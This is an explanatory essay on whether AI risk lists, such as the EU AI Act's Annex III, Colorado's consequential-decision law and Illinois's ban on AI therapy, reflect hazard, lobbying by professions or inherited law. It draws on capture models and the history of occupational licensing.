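# Do professional incumbents shape which AI uses are labelled high risk?

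## What a high-risk label does, and three explanations for it

A high-risk label is a status that a law or company policy gives to certain uses of artificial intelligence (AI) because its drafters judged them more dangerous than others. The text that names those uses is called a risk list. A use on the list usually stays legal, but the label brings duties, such as keeping records, testing for errors or putting a person in charge of oversight. Some of the uses that lawmakers restrict are also work that doctors, therapists and lawyers do for a living, and in many places only they may do it. This overlap has led to a dispute over whether the labels reflect danger, lobbying by the professions, or something more routine, such as habits carried over from older law.

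### Three legal instruments

Three easily confused kinds of law have very different effects on a company that wants to sell an AI system.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest alone. While preparing the proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would fall in that last group (European Commission, 2025). The Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two routes to the high-risk label. The first is for products, such as medical devices, that EU product-safety law already requires an outside body to assess. The second is for the stand-alone uses listed in *Annex III*, which cover eight areas ranging from hiring to the courts.

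Software that filters job applications is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The company that makes it (the "provider") has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and monitor the system in use. The employer that runs it (the "deployer") has to assign oversight to people with "competence, training and authority". Nobody involved needs a professional licence. The Annex III duties don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's note, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

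The label depends on what the provider intends the system for, which matters a good deal for general-purpose chatbots. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it.

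Several American states instead use a list of consequential decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or terms in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A landlord who scores rental applicants with software must tell them so beforehand. If the landlord turns someone down, the landlord must give that person a plain explanation within 30 days. The applicant can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the software, but again does not need a licence. A chatbot that only answers a tenant's questions about a lease falls outside the law if nobody markets it for such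 decisions and its usage policy forbids them.

Colorado's earlier (2024) law did use the term "high-risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the switch to the new framework, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that legislators also dropped the old law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. So legislators can remove the language of risk from a statute and still keep a list of sensitive uses.

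The third instrument is a reserved task, which is work that the law allows only a licence holder to do or supervise. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. If a high-risk label applied to a start-up's depression-treatment chatbot in the EU or Colorado, the start-up could hire compliance staff, do the paperwork and go on selling it. In Illinois, testing and paperwork cannot replace the licence, even if the chatbot outperformed therapists in a trial.

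### Hazard, baselines and rents

*Hazard* here means the expected harm of a use, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. This is close to the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which also combines the two. A scheduling assistant that gets one appointment in ten wrong may have a lower hazard than a diagnostic tool that misses one cancer in a thousand.

A hazard figure means little without a *human baseline*, the harm that occurs when a professional meets the same need or when nobody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool misses 30 of every 1,000 cases of some illness, that clinicians miss 20, and that 100 of every 1,000 people who see no one come to harm. If a share *q* of patients would otherwise see a clinician, the baseline is 20*q* + 100(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.6 the baseline is 52, so the tool reduces harm even though it is worse than a clinician. At *q*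 = 0.95 the baseline is 24, so the tool increases harm, and the break-even point is *q* = 0.875. Two people can therefore agree on how often the tool fails and still disagree about restricting it, because they assume different shares of patients would otherwise see a clinician.

An *occupational licence* is government permission that a person must have to do a given job. *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024), a background note by the OECD secretariat, cites estimates that licensing covers about 29% of American jobs and 22% of the European labour force. Lawyers and doctors need licences, as do hairdressers and driving instructors in some places. A licence's *scope of practice* is the set of tasks it permits. A dental hygienist's scope of practice may include cleaning teeth but not pulling them.

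The usual defence of licensing is that clients cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. Someone who loses a lawsuit may never learn whether the cause was a bad lawyer or a weak case. Economists call such services credence goods. The OECD note explains that if buyers cannot detect poor work, sellers have a reason to supply it at the average price, and good practitioners may leave the market. Much the same argument applies to AI advice, since a patient is no better able to judge a chatbot's answers than a doctor's.

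An *incumbent* is someone already licensed and earning from work that an AI system might do, such as a practising psychologist. *Rent* is income above what the work would earn if entry were open. If a notary charges €80 to certify a signature but would charge €50 if any competent person could offer the service, €30 of the fee is rent. Part of high pay is a return on years of training, not rent, which is one reason rents are hard to measure.

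*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated group, by its own action, turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. For example, an association that lobbies for its members and also decides who may join the trade could use its control over entry to keep numbers low. The OECD recommends separating the two functions for this reason. Capture depends on how a rule arose, so a rule that raises dentists' incomes is not captured if dentists did nothing to bring it about.

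### How a label can help a profession without a ban

The most obvious way a high-risk label affects competition is through compliance costs. Gowling WLG, a law firm advising businesses on the EU rules, warns that a company that wrongly treats its system as high-risk faces unnecessary costs and slower innovation, and may miss its market. Much of the compliance cost is fixed. If documentation and testing cost €200,000, a firm with 100,000 customers pays €2 per customer, while a firm with 1,000 pays €200. Small entrants drop out or raise their prices, so professionals face less competition even without a ban.

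Compliance costs can also hurt the profession, because professionals buy AI tools too and pay those costs in the price. The EU's rules reduce this effect by exempting some tools. Under Article 6, a system on the Annex III list avoids the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk and does one of a few limited tasks, such as improving the result of a completed human activity or doing preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. A tool that improves an expert's work can therefore avoid the label more easily than one that replaces the expert. There is a reasonable safety case for this, since the expert may catch mistakes, but it still gives tools that assist experts a commercial advantage.

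A *review requirement*, a rule that a licensed person must check or sign what an AI system produces, has a more direct effect on price. If a system drafts a treatment plan for a few cents and a therapist who charges $120 an hour needs 15 minutes to approve it, the plan cannot sell for much less than $30, however cheap computing becomes. The supply of therapists also limits the supply of plans. The AI company ends up selling to the profession instead of competing with it. Illinois has such a requirement for treatment plans. The EU and Colorado require a competent or trained human, which does not guarantee work for licence holders. But a cautious hospital or bank might well decide that a licence is the easiest proof of competence.

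Liability is the least predictable of these channels. The Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for support tasks only if they keep full responsibility for what it produces. This burdens therapists and gives them a reason to use AI less. It also means that AI can lawfully reach clients only through someone with a licence and, often, liability insurance, which many professions already require. Insurers can have a similar effect without an AI law. According to the OECD note, control over who may provide a service can be *de facto*, as when an insurer reimburses treatment only from a licensed specialist.

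None of these effects is evidence of motive. A legislature that cared only about patients might write the same review clause.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

The official explanation is that uses are labelled high risk because of the harm they could do. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe the category as narrow and reserved for systems that could seriously endanger people's health, safety or basic rights. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, *Article 7* requires it to weigh, among other things, the harm already documented, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, whether the outcome is reversible, and how much good the system does. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided this does not reduce overall protection.

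If this account is right, listed uses should cause more harm, or more severe harm, than comparable unlisted uses. Labels should be added or removed as the evidence changes, and it shouldn't matter whether the people who now do the work have a strong professional association. But the procedure has a gap. New entries are judged against the risk from AI uses *already on the list*, and no separate criterion covers the harm people do in the same work, which could be considered only under the criterion on benefits. A list could therefore follow hazard in the Act's sense and still restrict systems that do less harm than the people they replace.

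A second explanation is that labels depend on the organised strength of professions. This applies to AI what the OECD note calls the private interest critique of licensing, which comes from public choice theory and the Chicago school of economics. Professions are small groups with a single issue, they hold information that legislators need, and compulsory membership stops individual members from leaving the lobbying to others, while their opponents are the rest of the public. If a rule takes $3 a year from each of ten million clients and gives $3,000 to each of ten thousand practitioners, the total loss equals the total gain, but only the practitioners will attend the hearing on it. The explanation doesn't require bribery, and writers in this tradition mostly don't allege it.

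This explanation predicts that restrictions will cluster where AI competes with licensed work and be scarce where it competes with workers who have no licence and no strong association, even if mistakes are just as harmful. A mistranslated consent form, for example, can hurt a patient as badly as a lawyer's poor letter can hurt a client. The explanation also predicts that strictness will vary between states with the profession's political weight, not with local rates of harm, and that rules will require a *licensed* human where a competent one would do. The OECD note reports some evidence that occupations' political power explains differences in licensing between American states, but describes that evidence as limited and dated.

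The remaining explanation is that drafters inherited their categories from older law on discrimination, privacy and product safety. Under the EU's product route, an AI system in a medical device gets the high-risk label only if the older product rules already require outside assessment. Colorado's law also relies on earlier statutes. A lender that sends the notices that federal credit law requires need not send a second set if the first contains the same information. Colorado also exempts most health-care organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except when they act as employers, and it exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

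This explanation predicts that lists will match the older statutes domain by domain, sometimes word for word, and that harms no statute covers will go unlisted for years, even if they are serious. It also predicts that professional lobbying will have little visible effect. But older law can be a reason either to list a use, as with credit and employment, or to leave it off because another regulator already handles it. Article 7 includes the protection given by existing EU law among its criteria. Since the explanation fits both outcomes, it explains very little unless its defenders say beforehand which older laws should have which effect.

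Inheritance also raises the question of who shaped the older law, which had its own drafters and lobbyists. This matters most when the older law is a licensing law. The Illinois act defines who may give therapy by listing licences that the state already issued, so the AI rule inherits whatever mix of safety and self-interest produced those licences.

All three explanations can be partly true, even of a single law. The OECD note likewise treats the public-interest and private-interest theories of licensing as compatible. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing agency, IDFPR, cites both protecting patients from unqualified AI products and "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers as benefits of the law. A press release is weak evidence of why legislators voted as they did, but this one shows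 that officials saw no need to choose between the two. The explanations may also apply to different parts of the same text. Reports of harm could put a subject on the agenda, an older statute could supply the definitions, and a professional association could ask for the clause that requires a licensed reviewer. In that case it makes more sense to ask where each clause came from than to look for one motive behind the whole law.

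## Economic models of when a profession opposes a technology

Economists have studied since the 1970s why small groups so often get the rules they want. The early models deal with who wins and how much. A model from November 2026 applies the same reasoning to AI in health care and shows how a profession could welcome a technology at first and oppose it once it improves.

### Why small groups win, and why they don't win everything

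The private-interest view of licensing rests on the political advantage of small groups. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, traced this advantage to the difference between voting and shopping. Someone who prefers trains to planes can choose a train on every trip. A voter chooses rarely, and between whole packages of policies, so studying any one policy is seldom worth the effort. An organised industry can also offer a political party the votes and resources that the party needs. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit.

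A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so Stigler expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to seek control over entry instead. He also expected it to try to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine and building unions did by using building codes against labour-saving materials. An AI system that drafts wills is a useful tool for lawyers if only they can buy it, but a substitute for them if the public can buy it too.

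Stigler's evidence on a new technology came from trucks, which began to take freight from American railways in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railway hauls were long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislatures were worried about road damage. So the same regression contains evidence of both private and public interest. Stigler called the results of his other test, on when states began to license occupations, "not robust".

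In Stigler's account, regulation benefits one group at everyone else's expense. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into equations and found that the winning group should get less than it wants. Suppose a regulator sets a profession's fee to maximise political support. Cutting the fee by one dollar from the level that maximises the profession's profit costs practitioners almost nothing, because extra clients nearly make up for the lower price, but it saves every client a full dollar. The regulator will therefore cut the fee at least a little, until a further cut would gain no more support from clients than it would lose from practitioners.

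Changes in technology alter this balance. When costs fall, the regulator will normally divide the savings between lower prices and higher profits, so a profession is unlikely to keep everything it saves by using AI. Peltzman expected regulation to favour producers more when demand falls, which would imply more protection for a profession if AI reduces demand for its work.

The theory does not explain well how regulation begins. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection from Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman points out that industries often fight new regulation and gain influence over it only once it exists. They fought the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era and the labour laws of the New Deal, for example. He also recalls serving on a federal committee that tried to loosen freight regulation in 1970–71. Truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep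 the existing rules, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain from change did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked the plan. He revived it as president a few years later, when inflation was high and the government was paying for bankrupt railways, and Congress enacted the whole agenda.

Licensing laws are existing rules, while a high-risk label for AI is a new one. By Peltzman's reasoning, a profession has a clear interest in defending work already reserved for it, but it is much less obvious whether it would seek a new label.

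### Alliances between money and morals

Small groups rarely win by asking openly for higher incomes. After the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he found that companies sometimes feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983, explains this using the example of Sunday closing laws. In his account, Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut the legal bars for a day. The authorities are also content because the law is easy to administer.

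The Baptists can be right about alcohol even if the bootleggers profit, and the two groups don't have to meet. A patients' charity that has seen a chatbot give dangerous advice and an association of therapists worried about fees can support the same bill for different reasons. This makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any safety rule helps somebody's business. It is more useful when the allies would want different rules. If a bill let a chatbot that had passed a demanding clinical trial operate without a therapist, the charity might be satisfied, but a group that wanted to protect fees would not be.

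Yandle also considered the burdens on regulators themselves, including the consequences of mistakes and the work of enforcement. Simple, uniform rules reduce both. An inspector can check in minutes whether a licensed therapist approved a treatment plan, but checking whether software is as safe as a therapist requires a study. A legislature could require a licensed therapist's approval for that reason alone, without any lobbying.

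### A policymaker who weighs contributions against welfare

Stigler, Peltzman and Yandle leave open how much public harm a politician will accept in return for a group's support. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992, later published in the *American Economic Review*, 1994) models this as an auction. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that is best for itself, counting both total contributions and voters' welfare.

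Suppose a profession is the only lobby, and a rule would earn it $5 million and cost patients $6 million. If the government values a dollar of patients' welfare as much as 75 cents of contributions, it needs at least $4.5 million in contributions to accept the rule. The profession can pay that and still gain $0.5 million, so the rule passes. If the government values a dollar of patients' welfare as much as $2 of contributions, it needs $12 million, which is more than the profession would gain, so no deal is possible. The outcome is the same as if the government maximised the profession's gain plus λ (lambda) times patients' welfare, where λ is 0.75 in the first case and 2 in the second. "Contributions" can include any form of influence, such as expert advice or a publicity campaign.

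The model was about tariffs, and economists have mostly tested it on trade. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also titled *Protection for Sale*, applied it to American import barriers in 1983. The pattern across industries broadly fitted the model, but the government's estimated weight on welfare was about 0.98, against 0.02 for contributions. Lobbying had a detectable effect on which industries got protection, but the government seemed to require very large contributions in return. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, questioned the standard way of testing the model, so the 0.98 estimate is uncertain even for tariffs.

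### AI that first assists and then replaces

In all these models, a group knows from the start whether it gains or loses from a policy. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) keeps Grossman and Helpman's bargain but lets the group's interest change as the technology improves.

A radiologist, for example, charges a fee for each X-ray interpretation and written report, which the model calls a review. The margin on a review, θ (theta), is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time. AI can help with parts of the job, such as preparing images or taking measurements, so that the radiologist does the work at lower cost and still collects the fee. AI can also write the whole report alone, and then the fee disappears. Assistance comes first because a professional can catch the system's errors, while a system that works alone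 must be accurate enough not to need that check.

The providers' gain for each case that switches to AI is

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

Here *q* is the AI's capability (in the earlier example about baselines, it was the share of patients), B(q) is the savings that providers keep, and x(q) is the number of paid reviews they lose. Providers support adoption when *s* is positive and oppose it when *s* is negative.

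The central assumption is that each further improvement in AI saves less per review it displaces. Early improvements help with many reports and replace few, while later ones replace many but add little help because AI already assists with nearly everything. Providers' gain rises as long as the extra savings per displaced review exceed θ, then falls. It becomes negative only if providers eventually lose more income than they save.

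Fooken and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that the difficulty of reports follows a normal distribution, so that most are of middling difficulty. AI can assist with a report once *q* reaches the report's difficulty, but can replace it only once *q* is higher by a further amount δ (delta). If Φ(q) is the share of reports with difficulty below *q*, then

B(q) = bΦ(q) and x(q) = eΦ(q − δ)

where *b* is the full saving per case and *e* is the number of reviews that AI could eventually displace. They set b = 1/4, e = 1, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, measured in units of one review fee. A capability of zero means that AI can assist with half of all reports, since Φ(0) = 0.5.

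| Capability *q* | Savings kept | Reviews lost per case | Income lost | Providers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| −0.19 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 0.69 | 0.188 | 0.377 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 0.841 | 0.421 | −0.176 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.977 | 0.489 | −0.239 |
| No limit | 0.250 | 1 | 0.500 | −0.250 |

The peak is at δ/2 + ln[b/(θe)]/δ, which is 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19. With a $40 fee, radiologists would gain at most about $1.90 per case from AI and would eventually lose $10. They would start to oppose AI when its capability reached about 0.69, at which point it could replace 38% of reports.

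These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real profession, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Providers support the technology for longer if the savings are larger or the lag between assistance and replacement is longer. They oppose it sooner if their margin is higher or the technology displaces more reviews. If θ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the savings would always exceed the lost income and providers would never object. Software that takes measurements on an X-ray should therefore meet less resistance than software that reports normal X-rays without human review, even if both are equally good for patients.

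### Too little adoption, and reviews as the price of consent

A policymaker in the model, such as a public insurer, decides the share of cases that switch to AI. AI goes first to the cases where it helps patients most, so they gain less from each further case that switches. The best policy for patients would extend AI until switching the next case brought them no benefit. A policymaker under the providers' influence stops where switching the next case would still bring patients a benefit of −s(q)/λ. If providers lose from AI, this value is positive, and AI is not used in some cases where it would have benefited patients.

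Fooken and colleagues set λ at 0.75 and choose a simple formula for patients' value. At a capability of 0, patients would do best with AI in 45% of cases but get it in 48%, because providers still gain from it and push for more. When capability increases to 2, the best share for patients rises to 52% but the actual share falls to 40%. At 3, the figures are 55% and 39%.

Computer-aided detection in mammography may be a real example of the early stage, when providers favour a tool that assists them. Its use spread after Medicare, the American public insurer, began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

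So far the calculation assumes that an independent body decides how many AI-read cases a professional must review, and sets the number that is best for patients. If the policymaker controls this too, it has a second way to win the providers' support. Each extra review earns providers θ. The first few cost patients little, because they go to cases where a second look was nearly worth its fee, but the cost then rises at a rate *c*. The policymaker adds reviews until the benefit to providers equals the weighted cost to patients, which gives an excess of

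θ/(λc)

reviews per case. With *c* at 4, this is 0.5/(0.75 × 4), or one extra review in every six cases. At a capability of 2, patients would want a radiologist to review about 16 of every 100 AI-read X-rays, and the policymaker would require about 33.

The extra fees make AI less threatening to providers. Under-adoption now begins at a capability of about 1.01 instead of 0.69, and at a capability of 2 the share of cases using AI rises from 40% to 43%. But patients pay for unnecessary reviews in all of those cases, and their total loss more than doubles. In this example, patients would be better off if an independent body set the review requirement, even though providers would then resist AI more.

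The policymaker could instead give providers the same benefit in cash. At these values, that would cost patients 0.083 of a fee per case, while extra reviews cost them 0.056 because the reviews have some medical value. The reviews may also be less visible to voters than cash payments.

Excess reviews can occur without capture. Patients weigh a review against its full fee of 1, while the radiologist's time is worth only 0.5. A policymaker who valued a dollar to a doctor the same as a dollar to a patient would have a λ of 1 and would still require one extra review in eight, which is three quarters of the excess in the example. Using Goldberg and Maggi's estimate would change little here, since their measure of welfare includes the lobby's income and a weight of 0.98 corresponds to a λ of about 0.98.

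### How well the assumptions hold

The results depend heavily on whether providers earn a fee for each review. If an insurer pays a fixed amount per case, an extra review takes time but brings in nothing, so θ is negative. Providers then gain when AI replaces reviews, and their influence pushes the requirement below what patients need. If none of their income depends on reviews, θ is zero and the excess disappears. Fooken and colleagues mention a study of autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays in Danish public hospitals, where doctors earn salaries and lose no fee when software reads a scan. Salaried doctors could still worry about fewer jobs in ten years, which the model leaves out. Hourly billing by lawyers raises a different problem for the model, because a tool that halves the time a contract takes also halves the bill. Even AI that only assists lawyers may therefore reduce their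 income unless they change how they charge.

The example also assumes that providers keep the savings from AI after it has replaced their reports, as a practice that owned the software might. If someone else keeps the income from cases that AI handles alone, opposition starts at a capability of 0.07 instead of 0.69. A chatbot that a company sells directly to the public saves therapists nothing, so *B* is zero. Therapists lose income starting with the first client who switches, so they oppose it from the start. But if most users would otherwise have had no therapy, *x* is small and therapists have little to lose. The share of users who would otherwise see a professional therefore affects the profession's income as well as the human baseline.

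Only one group lobbies in the model, but hospitals and insurers may want the savings from AI, and AI companies want the sales. In Grossman and Helpman's original model, if lobbies represented every citizen, their efforts would cancel out and the government would choose free trade. Professions should therefore have less influence where they face a well-funded opponent. That opponent may not act, though. In Peltzman's freight example, the railways and shippers had both money and a motive but mostly stayed quiet.

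The most serious simplification is the assumption that everyone knows how good the AI is. In practice, a regulator may have only a few studies, perhaps from hospitals unlike the one that will use the system, and much of the relevant expertise belongs to the profession. In their 2020 comments to the US Food and Drug Administration, radiology's professional bodies cited variable performance as a reason to keep physician review. Fooken and colleagues accept that such precaution can be good for patients, and they include it in the patient optimum, to which the excess is added. They also note that liability law tends to favour doctors who follow standard practice over those who follow an AI recommendation. They say they attribute no motives to particular decisions.

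Even with perfect information, better AI does not necessarily widen the gap between actual and ideal adoption. The model assumes that providers gain or lose the same amount on every case. But if AI spreads quickly into more complicated cases, it may still only assist providers in the cases it has reached most recently, and they could have less reason to resist it there.

The model also takes regulatory approval as given. It describes what an insurer covers and how many reviews it requires, so it applies to high-risk labels only by analogy. The analogy works well for a review requirement like the one in Illinois, but less well for the EU AI Act's paperwork duties, because they add no paid reviews. A profession acting on income alone would care much more about the review clause than about the label, and might oppose a label that made its own tools more expensive.

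Fooken and colleagues make three predictions. First, opposition to autonomous AI should be stronger where providers earn a fee per review than where they receive a salary or a fixed payment per case. Second, under fee-for-service, review requirements should exceed what is best for patients, and the excess should grow with providers' influence. Third, providers' influence should favour assistive AI over autonomous AI by more than their relative value to patients justifies. The first prediction is the easiest to check, because payment systems are public and differ between countries and between hospitals. Testing the other two requires estimating how much review patients need, which is usually what the profession and the AI company disagree about.

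## What the history of occupational licensing shows

Occupational licensing has a much longer record than AI regulation from which to judge whether governments restrict work because it is dangerous or because practitioners lobby for restrictions. Wright's *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* surveyed 15,000 early American statutes and found that only doctors, lawyers and ship pilots needed a licence in the modern sense. States have since passed their own licensing laws at different times, so economists can compare the same job in places that require a licence and places that don't.

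### Which jobs states regulated, and when

The fullest history is *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026). It uses the text of old laws to date the regulation of over 250 occupations in 48 states between 1870 and 2020. Besides licensing, it covers two milder kinds of rule: certification, which protects a job title but lets anyone do the work, and registration, which only requires workers to notify the state.

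Danger was harder to measure, because nobody in 1910 kept national records of the harm done by, for example, bad plumbers. Carollo and colleagues built three scores from O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey of what each job involves. "Criticality" combines how serious a mistake would be with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. Surgeons score 2.35 standard deviations above the average occupation, plumbers 0.11 above and barbers 0.30 below. The other two scores measure how complex the work is, as a proxy for how hard it is for a client to judge, and how much contact the worker has with the public.

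People in licensed jobs might describe their work as riskier because it is licensed. To reduce this bias, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the scores from written descriptions of each job's tasks and used the predictions instead of the survey answers. They could also apply the same model to government job dictionaries from 1939 and 1977, which contain task descriptions but no ratings.

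The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely a state is to regulate an occupation when one score is one standard deviation higher and the other two are the same. In 2020, the state regulated the occupation in about 17% of the state-and-occupation pairs in the data, so an increase of seven points is large.

| Score | 2020, all occupations | 2020, within the same broad field | 2020, without health care | 1940, all occupations |
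|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Complexity | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Contact with the public | 9.1 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

States also regulated riskier work earlier. They regulated lawyers, pharmacists and physicians first, and these occupations had some of the highest scores. Between 1900 and 1950, regulation spread to occupations with lower and lower scores, including hairdressers and manicurists. Every state now licenses barbers and cosmetologists, although their work is less critical and less complex than average.

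This is roughly what one would expect if legislators cared about hazard, although the scores measure how dangerous the work could plausibly be, not how many people it hurt. The lobbying explanation predicts the same pattern. A law that keeps out bad dentists helps the remaining dentists by reducing competition and by making patients trust dentists more and pay more for them, whereas a similar law for typists would help them only by reducing competition. Associations therefore gain most from licensing where clients fear being harmed. Carollo and colleagues prove this in a model based on Grossman and Helpman's, and the result holds even if politicians care only about contributions.

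The model also predicts that rules will tend to be stricter than is best for the public, and some of the history is consistent with this. States eventually turned more than half of their certification and registration rules into licensing. They permanently repealed fewer than 5% of all the rules in the data, often after the job had almost vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers.

The history also supports the inheritance explanation. California, New York and Texas were the first to regulate about a quarter of the occupations, and other states copied their neighbours. Before 1940, a state had about a 1.9% chance of regulating a given unregulated occupation in any year. If all its neighbours already regulated that occupation, the chance was 2.8 percentage points higher. The effect of neighbours was smaller after 1980 but still more than doubled the usual rate. Party politics also mattered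 more by then, and new rules were more likely under Democratic control of a state's government and less likely under Republican control. Because states copy each other, a legislature can adopt a rule that a profession in a distant state wrote decades earlier, without any lobbying at home.

### Competition and organisation

To separate the effect of private interests on licensing from the effect of danger, Carollo and colleagues looked for a change that affected practitioners' incomes but not the riskiness of their work, and found one in European immigration between 1870 and 1940. Immigrants tended to settle where people from the same country already lived, and each nationality favoured certain jobs. In 1900, for example, most foreign-born accountants were British, and nearly half of foreign-born massage practitioners were Scandinavian. When British arrivals increased nationally, accountants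 in states with many British residents could expect more competition than accountants elsewhere. The researchers used these patterns to predict the number of new immigrants per native worker in each occupation and state. They used predictions instead of actual arrivals because a state's own economy could affect both its laws and immigration.

One additional predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the probability of regulation by about 11%, and of licensing by about 13%. An inflow that large would double an all-native workforce, so ordinary inflows would have had small effects. Over ten-year periods the estimates were only 2% and 3%. The direction of the effect still supports the lobbying explanation, as does the fact that many laws required citizenship or English. One historian argues that citizenship rules protected America's young accounting profession from British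 competitors. Regulation also seems to have worked as a barrier to immigrants, since the predictions matched actual immigration into an occupation much less closely after a state had regulated it.

A second test used the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including nursing, law and accountancy. Within five years of an association's founding, the probability that the state regulated the occupation (including by certification or registration) rose by just over 20 percentage points compared with states without an association. The probability had not been rising faster beforehand in the states that gained associations, so some other trend is less likely to explain the increase.

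The averages combine very different results across occupations. Accountants, pharmacists and registered nurses show the clearest jumps. Physicians and lawyers show weaker ones, partly because many of their associations existed long before modern licensing. Civil engineers show none, and their national society at first opposed licensing and fought bills in several states, so a profession can organise without wanting its work restricted. The founding of national associations, dated for 61 occupations, had no clear immediate effect on state laws. Regulation increased gradually around those years.

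The 20-point figure is hard to interpret because many associations formed in order to get a law. In 1906 Maryland's nursing association described state registration as the main early work of all the state nursing societies, and 12 of the 21 had already succeeded. A founding date may therefore mark the start of a campaign that nurses had already decided on. Organised practitioners still got what they asked for, but the figure does not measure how much influence a century-old association can have when a new competitor appears.

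### Political spending and the boundaries between professions

Established professions argue more about scope of practice, meaning which tasks each profession may perform, than about whether to have licences. Nurse practitioners have advanced training and can diagnose and treat patients, but some states require a physician to supervise or collaborate with them. These supervision and collaboration rules are the closest precedent for a review requirement on AI, because one group's income can depend on a rule that it oversee another group's work.

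McMichael (2017), in *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, compared state restrictions on nurse practitioners and physician assistants with spending by health-care interest groups in state elections. States were more likely to keep the restrictions where physicians' groups spent more, and more likely to let these workers practice independently where hospitals' groups spent more. Nurses' groups had a smaller influence, and the groups that included physician assistants had almost none. Hospitals employ these workers and gain from using them more freely, so the pattern fits the idea that a profession has less influence when it faces a rich opponent.

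Spending does not prove that money bought the laws. Groups may give to legislators who already agree with them, or spend most where a bill is about to come to a vote. But patient safety alone would not easily explain why hospitals' money and physicians' money are associated with opposite rules. The dispute continues. The American Medical Association's *April 24, 2026: State Advocacy Update* describes the association's work with state societies against bills to reduce supervision, most of which concern nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists.

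### Who gains and who loses from a licence

A profession could lobby for a licensing rule that also benefits the public, so the effects of licensing need to be studied separately from its causes. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimates these effects for occupations that some states license and others don't. Opticians, for example, need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. The paper uses a national survey that has included questions about licences since 2015 to compare the share of licensed workers in each job and state with wages and employment there. It estimates that licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

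They then inferred welfare from these changes. If licensing made a service much better, clients would keep buying it despite higher prices, and total spending would hold up. If the higher wage were worth the extra training, people would still enter the job. Neither spending nor entry held up enough to suggest that the benefits matched the higher prices and extra training. For every $10 that licensing added to the price, clients valued the service only about $8 more, and higher wages covered only about 60% of what the required training cost workers. If a service was worth $100 million a year to its workers and clients together, licensing reduced that value by about $12 million, with workers losing $8.4 million and clients $3.6 million.

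Workers' associations ask for licensing rules even though workers lose most from them, probably because many licensing laws exempt people already in the job from some or all of the new requirements. These incumbents get the higher wage without the training costs that later entrants pay. An average over all workers can therefore show a loss even if incumbents gain.

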